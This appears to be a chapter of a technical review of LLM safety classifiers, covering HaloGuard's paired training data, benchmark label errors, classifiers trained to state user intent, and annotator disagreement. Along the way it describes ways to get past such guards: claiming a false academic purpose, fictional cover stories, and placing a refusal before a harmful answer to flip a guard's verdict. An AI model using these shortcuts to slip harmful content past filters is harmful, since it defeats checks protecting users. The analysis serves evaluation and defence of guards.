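HaloGuard's developers compare it only with Qwen3Guard's strict mode, which gives the small model a lead of 4.7 points. The last row, from *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, reduces that lead to 0.9 points. It somewhat overstates Qwen3Guard's performance, because an operator can't see the results before choosing a mode.

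The remaining lead comes entirely from WildGuardTest. Without that benchmark, the small HaloGuard averages 90.1 and Qwen3Guard 90.2, while the 4B model averages 91.4. The training half of the WildGuard collection was also HaloGuard's largest outside source of realistic prompts, with 49,550 records, so the WildGuardTest prompts may have resembled its training data. That resemblance can't be the whole explanation, since the WildGuard model trained on the same collection and scored 88.9. The small HaloGuard has a tenth of Qwen3Guard's parameters, so even a tie would be a good result.

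### Reviewing the apparent misses

The developers reviewed 1,420 of HaloGuard's apparent errors on the English benchmarks against their constitution. They judged the benchmark's label wrong in 731 cases (51.5%), the guard wrong in 648, and 41 unclear. They found wrong labels in 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. For example, the benchmarks labelled requests for a joke about men and a plan for world domination as harmful.

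Correcting these labels raises the small model's F1 from 90.9 to 95.3 and lowers its false negative rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. Its false positive rate falls from 4.3% to 3.2%, mostly because the corrections relabel as harmless some prompts that the guard had passed.

The examples are convincing, but the method favours HaloGuard. The developers call the corrected scores conservative because they reviewed only some of the errors, but they reviewed none of the verdicts scored as correct. If a benchmark wrongly labels a joke as harmful and HaloGuard flags it, that still counts as a success. The developers also corrected the labels for HaloGuard alone, so its higher score can't be compared with those of other guards.

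A "wrong" label can also reflect a different policy. When Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors by an early version of HaloGuard 2.0, they counted such disagreements separately. They found wrong labels in 19.4% of cases and policy disagreements in 18.1%, and blamed the guard in 66.6%. (Some errors had two causes.)

### Did the pairs make the difference?

The developers credit the twins, along with the varied style and the ordinary prompts, for the benchmark results. But they report no results for a version trained without twins, and HaloGuard also differs from its rivals in nearly everything else, including its base model and policy. They also don't report how often HaloGuard 1.0 judges both members of a pair correctly, the measure that the twins should improve most directly.

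The comparison with Qwen3Guard doesn't isolate the effect of the twins either, because Qwen3Guard also trained on pairs. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the example of a question about making a bomb paired with one about making a cake. Only the topic differs, so a filter that flags by topic would get both right. HaloGuard's pairs are harder because both prompts share a topic.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test. It compares two versions of a simple classifier that looks for prompt injections in an agent's work. One was trained on standard data, and the other was also trained on the same tool outputs with the injection removed, harmless texts with the same formatting, and material from runs without any attack. The added data reduced false alarms on the injection-free copies from 59% to 17% in one setting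 and from 39% to 6% in another. Detection of plain injections hardly changed in the first setting (97% to 96%) but fell from 89% to 58% in the second. In the second setting, a measure of how well the scores rank attacks above harmless cases rose only from 0.91 to 0.92, so much of the change may amount to a higher threshold.

Training on pairs has had a similar effect on a chat model's own refusals. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer other political questions. Adding pairs to the training data cut refusals of harmless prompts from 32.9% to 4.2% on 1,539 unfamiliar pairs. Refusals of the harmful prompts in those pairs also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%. The researchers caution that their training sets weren't perfectly matched, so the pairs may not be the only cause.

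HaloGuard 2.0 provides the most detailed evidence, although it judges answers instead of prompts. Its first version judged the prompt and mostly ignored the answer (see the first chapter). In an early attempt to fix this, Lenin and colleagues trained it on pairs in which different language models had written the safe and unsafe answers. The share of test pairs it judged correctly rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 on six benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. They think the guard had partly learned to recognise which model wrote an answer, so they now have the same model write both.

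The released version averages the original guard's weights with those of a copy trained on 106,043 new answers. On six benchmarks, F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6, false positives fell from 23.0% to 14.3% and false negatives fell from 30.2% to 19.5%. Both error rates fell, so a different threshold can't explain the improvement. But the new answers targeted mistakes the guard had made on those benchmarks, which probably inflates the gain.

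Averaging also affected the results. In an earlier round, the copy trained on pairs had a lower F1 than the original guard (69.1 against 72.8) but was better at detecting when an answer turns harmful partway through. In another comparison, the copy caught 72.6% of these shifts and the averaged model caught 47.6%, though the averaged model had the higher F1. A guard can therefore score higher on benchmarks while being less sensitive to the change the pairs were meant to teach.

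### A stated purpose as a new shortcut

HaloGuard's harmless twins add a legitimate purpose, such as journalism or the study of history, so they change more than a minimal edit like the swap of "own" for "neighbour's". A guard could learn to allow requests that state such a purpose, regardless of what they ask for. Someone might then get a harmful question past it by saying the question is for a class.

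*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) describes a comparable shortcut in guards that judge answers. WildGuard's training data contains no harmful answer that includes a refusal. Guards learned to treat the wording of a refusal as a sign of safety, so putting a refusal in front of a harmful answer can change the verdict to harmless.

The twins may contain other clues. The developers' specification for each twin lists four to six real laws, cases or organisations and ends by ruling out operational detail. If the generated prompts repeat these features, the guard could learn that prompts citing a statute or asking for "no instructions" are safe.

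The policy text that Astroware supplies with the small HaloGuard model also counts sensitive topics as safe when they have a "clearly academic or defensive framing". The page demonstrates the guard with two questions about chlorine gas. In one, the user states an intention to hurt people. In the other, the user asks, for a history class, what inspectors found in Syria. The questions differ in both purpose and content, so the correct verdicts don't show which difference the guard relied on.

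As a precaution, the developers' generator must not accept a harmful request as harmless just because it is framed as fiction or history. The jailbreak patterns also include false claims of research or education, so stated purposes appear in harmful examples as well as harmless ones.

It is hard to tell whether there are enough harmful prompts that state a false purpose. Suppose all 155,769 harmless twins in the pool state a legitimate purpose and 7,000 harmful prompts state a false one. About 96% of the prompts with a stated purpose would then be harmless, compared with 65% of the final dataset, so a stated purpose would be a strong clue that a prompt is harmless. The actual number of harmful prompts with a false purpose could be much higher, since 74,419 prompts have a jailbreak pattern, but that total includes harmless prompts and many other kinds of disguise.

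The precaution is weaker in other languages. The developers translated the harmful prompts, their harmless counterparts, and some handmade examples with invented personas and fictional settings, but not the versions with jailbreak patterns. Apart from those handmade examples, a stated legitimate purpose in Hindi or Swahili appears mainly in harmless training prompts. Chinese script had a similar imbalance earlier, when it appeared only in harmful prompts.

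A direct test would vary the stated purpose and the request separately. It would include the questions about getting into a neighbour's locked car and into one's own, each with and without the claim that it is for a course on vehicle security. A guard that responds to the request rather than the stated purpose should flag both versions of the question about the neighbour's car and pass the other two. The developers report no such test, but they run a weekly competition in which people attack an AI agent protected by the guard, and they retrain the guard on the attacks that succeed. The competition could turn up attacks that rely on false purposes, but entries must be in English, and the developers have not yet published figures on whether the guard is improving.

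## Training classifiers to state the user's intent

A guard trained on HaloGuard's pairs has to infer from many examples which parts of a request matter. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach. Its classifier writes a sentence describing what the user wants, then gives its verdict.

Stating the user's intent in a sentence before giving a verdict could, in principle, help a classifier with both invariance and sensitivity. A plain question about getting into one's own locked car and the same question set in a story should produce the same sentence, and therefore the same verdict. Changing "own" to "neighbour's" should produce a different sentence. But the sentence has to keep the detail that decides the verdict, in this case whose car it is, because "The user wants to open a locked car" would fit either version.

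### Choosing and labelling difficult prompts

The training data is AIMS (Annotated Intents for Model Safety), whose prompts come from WildGuardMix. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) built that dataset to train the WildGuard model. GPT-4 wrote most of the plain prompts, and a program disguised many of them using tactics from real jailbreaks. Most labels therefore depend on the instructions given to GPT-4 and on its own later checks. Rao and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with human votes on 500 items and found that the two agreed on prompt harm for 92% of them.

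To find difficult prompts, Ferrao and colleagues trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the English training data and ran them on the rest. They selected prompts whose average harm score was between 0.35 and 0.65. About 70% of these were disguised.

Six university students then read the prompts without seeing the original labels. For each prompt, they wrote a one-sentence intent and chose one of four labels, from "completely safe" to "completely harmful". The researchers later merged the four labels into two. They had told the students to infer the intent from the prompt alone and to describe the user's goal rather than the framing that disguised it. For example, one prompt asks a fictional sharpshooter how to hit targets in the video game PUBG. The annotator wrote that the user wants tips on improving their aim in a video game, and labelled the prompt completely safe.

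The median annotation took 57 seconds. The researchers removed 11% of the annotations, mostly because annotators had marked the prompts as unsuitable, which left 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

### Four ways to train on intents

The simplest method is supervised learning, in which the model learns to reproduce the human intent followed by the label. Llama 3.1 8B trained this way had an F1 of 75.0 on validation data, compared with 66.8 when it learned to produce only the label.

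Preference learning trains the model to favour the human annotation over a rejected answer. The rejected answers come from the supervised model, which suggests ten intents for each prompt and then chooses a label for each intent. One version of the method rejects intents that come with a wrong label. Another rejects intents that come with the right label but that a larger language model, Gemma 3 27B, judges to misdescribe the request. Gemma agreed with a human expert on 74% of 100 sampled decisions, while two people agreed with each other on 80%.

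In distillation, a large "teacher" model writes reasoning for a smaller "student" to imitate. The teacher, gpt-oss-120b, received the correct label and the human intent, and wrote reasoning that led to both. The student, Gemma 3 12B, learned to produce the reasoning, the intent and the label.

Ferrao and colleagues report that distillation with intents beat distillation without them in 9 of 12 combinations of teacher and student. But they tried two kinds of intent, human-written and model-written, and counted the better one. If intents made no difference, one of those two versions would still beat both the other and distillation without intents in about 8 of the 12 combinations by chance.

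A more controlled comparison kept the teacher, student and prompts the same. Replacing WildGuardMix's labels with the students' labels raised the average F1 on five benchmarks from 80.0 to 81.1, and adding the human intents raised it to 82.2. The new labels therefore helped about as much as the intents.

The fourth method is reinforcement learning. For each prompt, Llama 3.1 8B writes 16 attempts, each with reasoning, an intent and a label. Training then makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. The score is

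*R* = *R*(format) × *R*(label) × *R*(length) × *R*(intent).

- *R*(format) is 1 if the output has the required form, 0.5 or 0.1 if extra text follows it, and 0 if the software can't read it.
- *R*(label) is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the wrong one.
- *R*(length) is 1 if the intent is between 50% and 150% of the length of the human one, and 0.5 otherwise.
- *R*(intent) is 1, 0.5 or 0.1, depending on whether the Gemma judge considers the intent a good, decent or bad match for the human one.

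The four parts of the reward are multiplied, so a wrong label earns zero. If they were added, the model could earn most of the reward by describing requests well while labelling them wrongly. A correct label earns 1 with a faithful intent but only 0.1 with a bad one. The judge is told to rate an intent as bad if it leaves out a detail that changes whether the request is harmful, so dropping "neighbour's" from the car question should greatly reduce the reward.

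This design relies heavily on accurate labels. If an annotator mislabelled a prompt, the model gets no reward for the right verdict, even if it describes the request well.

### Results on opposite kinds of error

The researchers tested the models on five benchmarks. On XSTest the main risk is false alarms, while WildGuardTest contains many disguised harmful prompts, so missed harm matters more there. The table shows F1 scores.

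| Model | XSTest | WildGuardTest | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 90.4 | 76.2 | 74.9 |
| Llama, supervised | 90.8 | 85.6 | 79.2 |
| Llama, preference learning, wrong labels rejected | 88.4 | 85.6 | 81.2 |
| Llama, preference learning, unfaithful intents rejected | 90.9 | 85.1 | 80.9 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning, label reward | 90.4 | 87.1 | 81.8 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning, label and intent reward | 95.8 | 86.3 | 83.6 |
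| Gemma 3 12B, untrained | 90.2 | 85.3 | 80.2 |
| Gemma, distillation with human intents | 93.6 | 87.6 | 82.2 |
| WildGuard 7B | 94.5 | 88.8 | 80.4 |
| Nemotron Safety 4B | 85.1 | 85.2 | 80.9 |
| GPT-5.4, untrained | 92.0 | 88.0 | 81.5 |

("Untrained" means without training on AIMS.) The model trained by reinforcement learning with the intent reward had the best average, which is impressive for an 8B model trained on so few prompts. It takes about 25 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 5 for the supervised version, because it writes out its reasoning.

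Four of the five benchmarks that Ferrao and colleagues call external have some connection to the training. WildGuardTest belongs to the same collection as AIMS, and that collection also includes harmless prompts modelled on XSTest's categories. The researchers used other parts of ToxicChat and Aegis 2.0 to choose which trained models to report. On the fifth benchmark, OpenAI Moderation, the best model scored 80.9, compared with 76.1 for untrained Llama, so the improvement isn't limited to benchmarks connected to the training.

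The preference learning results are less convincing. The researchers trained each version ten times on different sets of rejected intents and reported the run that did best on the validation data. The supervised model they started from scored 79.2. The average over the ten runs was 79.5 when they rejected wrong labels, a gain of 0.3 points, and 78.6 when they rejected unfaithful intents, a loss of 0.6.

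To test whether rewarding faithful intents helps beyond asking for them, the researchers trained another model with the same instructions, including the requirement to write an intent, but with only the format and label rewards. Its average F1 was 81.8, compared with 83.6 for the model trained with the full reward. Resampling the test prompts gives 95% confidence intervals of 80.7–83.0 and 82.4–84.7, which overlap slightly. These intervals don't include variation between training runs, which was about one point in the preference learning experiments. The full reward also includes the length reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the judge's contribution.

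Adding the intent and length rewards raised F1 by 5.4 points on XSTest and 5.8 on ToxicChat, but lowered it by 0.8 on WildGuardTest and 2.5 on Aegis 2.0. This may be because the model became less inclined to flag prompts, which raising the classification threshold could also achieve.

The paper reports only F1, but this still bounds the number of errors. If the test used all 450 XSTest prompts, an F1 of 90.4 means 35–43 errors and an F1 of 95.8 means 16–18. The total would then have fallen by more than half, but the scores don't show how many of the errors were false alarms.

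### Did one model improve on both?

Reinforcement learning with the full reward raised Llama's F1 above its starting point by 5.4 points on XSTest and 10.1 on WildGuardTest. Distillation raised Gemma's by 3.4 and 2.3 points, respectively. No model was best on both benchmarks. WildGuard scored 2.5 points higher than the best intent-trained Llama on WildGuardTest but 1.3 points lower on XSTest.

Neither score directly measures invariance or sensitivity. The paper doesn't report how often verdicts change when somebody rewords a prompt, or how often a model classifies both members of a matched pair correctly.

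Ferrao and colleagues also found that 69% of the supervised model's 205 errors on WildGuardTest were harmful prompts that it called safe. Combined with the model's F1, this implies that it missed about 19% of harmful prompts and flagged about 7% of harmless ones. On ToxicChat, which contains real conversations, 52% of the model's 252 errors were false alarms.

The methods tended to correct different mistakes. Preference learning was better at detecting harm hidden behind cover stories. In one case, a prompt asks a fictional chemistry professor about an invented substance resembling a known toxin. The supervised model repeated the "hypothetical" framing in its statement of intent and classified the prompt as safe. After preference learning, the model mentioned the toxin in its statement and classified the prompt as harmful. Reinforcement learning was better at correcting false alarms, such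 as one triggered by a request in Portuguese for a program that downloads YouTube videos.

At least one method corrected 69% of the supervised model's errors on WildGuardTest and 73% of those on ToxicChat. But the analysis leaves out prompts that the supervised model had judged correctly, so it doesn't count new mistakes. There must have been many, because preference learning with wrong labels rejected had the same F1 on WildGuardTest as the supervised model, which means its new errors roughly cancelled out its corrections.

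Its XSTest score also fell by 2.4 points, which suggests it may have caught more hidden harm partly by flagging more prompts. The model trained by reinforcement learning with the full reward did better than the supervised model on XSTest and ToxicChat, and slightly better on WildGuardTest. If it had just labelled more prompts "safe" across the board, it would probably have done worse on WildGuardTest, where most of the supervised model's errors were harmful prompts it missed. This is modest evidence that the model learned to separate harmful and harmless prompts better.

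It is less clear that the written intent produces the verdict. For the prompt "Impersonate a data scientist", the supervised model and the reinforcement learning model wrote the same intent, but one called it harmful and the other safe. Ferrao and colleagues think reinforcement learning ties the verdict more closely to the intent. A more direct test would be to replace a model's written intent with a different one and check whether its verdict changes.

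### How disagreement limits error rates

All these scores treat the benchmark labels as correct. On the AIMS prompts that more than one student had labelled, agreement on safe or harmful was moderate, with a Cohen's κ of 0.55. This measure corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*),

where *pₒ* is the observed share of agreement and *pₑ* is the share expected by chance. If about half the labels are harmful, *pₑ* is 0.5, and a κ of 0.55 means that two annotators agree on about 78% of prompts.

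κ can't be read without knowing how common each label is. In a different study, Mishra and colleagues had two people label whole exchanges, few of which were harmful. They agreed on 92.6%, yet κ was only 0.66. One marked 161 exchanges as harmful and the other 103, so a reported rate of harm could change by a third depending on who did the labelling.

Ferrao and colleagues note that most disagreements in AIMS were between neighbouring categories on the four-point scale. Such disagreements can still change the final label, because "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" are neighbours but lead to different labels.

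A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose every prompt has a true label and each annotator independently gets it wrong with probability *e*. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.78,

which gives an *e* of about 0.13. A perfect classifier would then disagree with a single annotator's labels 13% of the time. A classifier that was really wrong on 10% of prompts would appear to be wrong on about 20%. A reported error rate of 5% on such prompts would be suspicious, because it would suggest that the classifier had learned the annotators' habits.

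The students' labels matched WildGuardMix's on 72% of prompts. The students changed 15% of prompts from safe to harmful and 12% from harmful to safe. They changed 19% of disguised prompts from safe to harmful, compared with 7% of plain ones. On the same assumptions, about 20% of WildGuardMix's labels for these prompts would be wrong. This is consistent with the 92% agreement that Rao and colleagues found, because AIMS includes only prompts that were difficult for classifiers trained on those labels, and mislabelled prompts are likely to be among them.

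Benchmarks with several annotators per prompt should be more reliable. WildGuardTest uses the majority vote of three people, whose agreement on prompt harm was also 0.55 (Fleiss' κ, which allows more than two annotators). If each annotator is wrong 13% of the time, the majority is wrong about 5% of the time, or on roughly 80 prompts. Rao and colleagues then checked the labels that GPT-4 disagreed with, which should have removed some errors but not those that GPT-4 shared. WildGuard's lead of 2.5 points over the best intent-trained model is probably only 30–50 prompts.

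These estimates assume that the annotators make independent mistakes. If a cover story fools most people, they will agree on the wrong label, and κ won't reveal it. All six students were also about 20–25 years old and had taken courses in language processing, so a more varied group might disagree more.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement between annotators: they misunderstand the task, the policy is unclear, or they hold different values. Better training addresses misunderstandings and clearer rules address an unclear policy, but when values differ, a majority vote hides the minority's view. Some of the benchmark labels that *HaloGuard 1.0* reports as wrong may reflect different values rather than mistakes.

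The errors that none of the methods corrected include such cases. The annotators labelled a request for "hot truth or dare tasks" as safe, but all four models flagged it. Another prompt, from a supposed civil engineer, asked for a way to demolish a large old structure in a simulated world. The annotators labelled it harmful, but all four models passed it. Either label is defensible for each prompt.

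### When the prompt doesn't reveal the intent

Even a careful annotator can't recover information that the prompt doesn't contain. A locksmith and a thief could send exactly the same question about opening a car, and a classifier whose only input is the question must give both the same verdict.

Wording can also suggest an intent without changing the information requested. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (a 2025 OpenAI paper by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues) gives two questions about igniting a material used in fireworks. One reads like a technical exercise, and the other sounds slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's o3 answered the first in full and refused the second, although both asked for the same details. Training a classifier to infer intent might make this worse, because the more suspicious wording is evidence of intent, though weak.

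Yuan and colleagues therefore trained GPT-5 to consider what its answer would make possible as well as what the user seems to want. The model can give general information where detailed instructions would be dangerous, though it should still refuse when a user states a harmful goal. A filter that reads only prompts can't adjust the answer this way, but it can send uncertain cases to a classifier that also reads the answer.

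Another approach is to treat uncertain intent as its own category. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 sets of prompts, each with a harmless, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task. Human reviewers accepted the "ambiguous" label for 98% of the ambiguous prompts. This figure isn't comparable with the agreement on AIMS, because the reviewers were checking a proposed label on prompts that had already passed several filters. It does suggest that people can often recognise ambiguity even where they might disagree about harm. The benchmark tests assistants, whose answers to the ambiguous prompts often changed from safe to unsafe after small changes in wording.

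Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label serves a similar purpose for a classifier. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports that doubling the safe training examples was enough to make a model reclassify some borderline texts from unsafe to safe. The developers then trained one set of models on extra safe examples and another on extra unsafe ones, and gave the label to texts on which the two sets disagreed. The label therefore marks texts whose classification depends on the mix of training examples, and these may not be the texts human judges disagree about.
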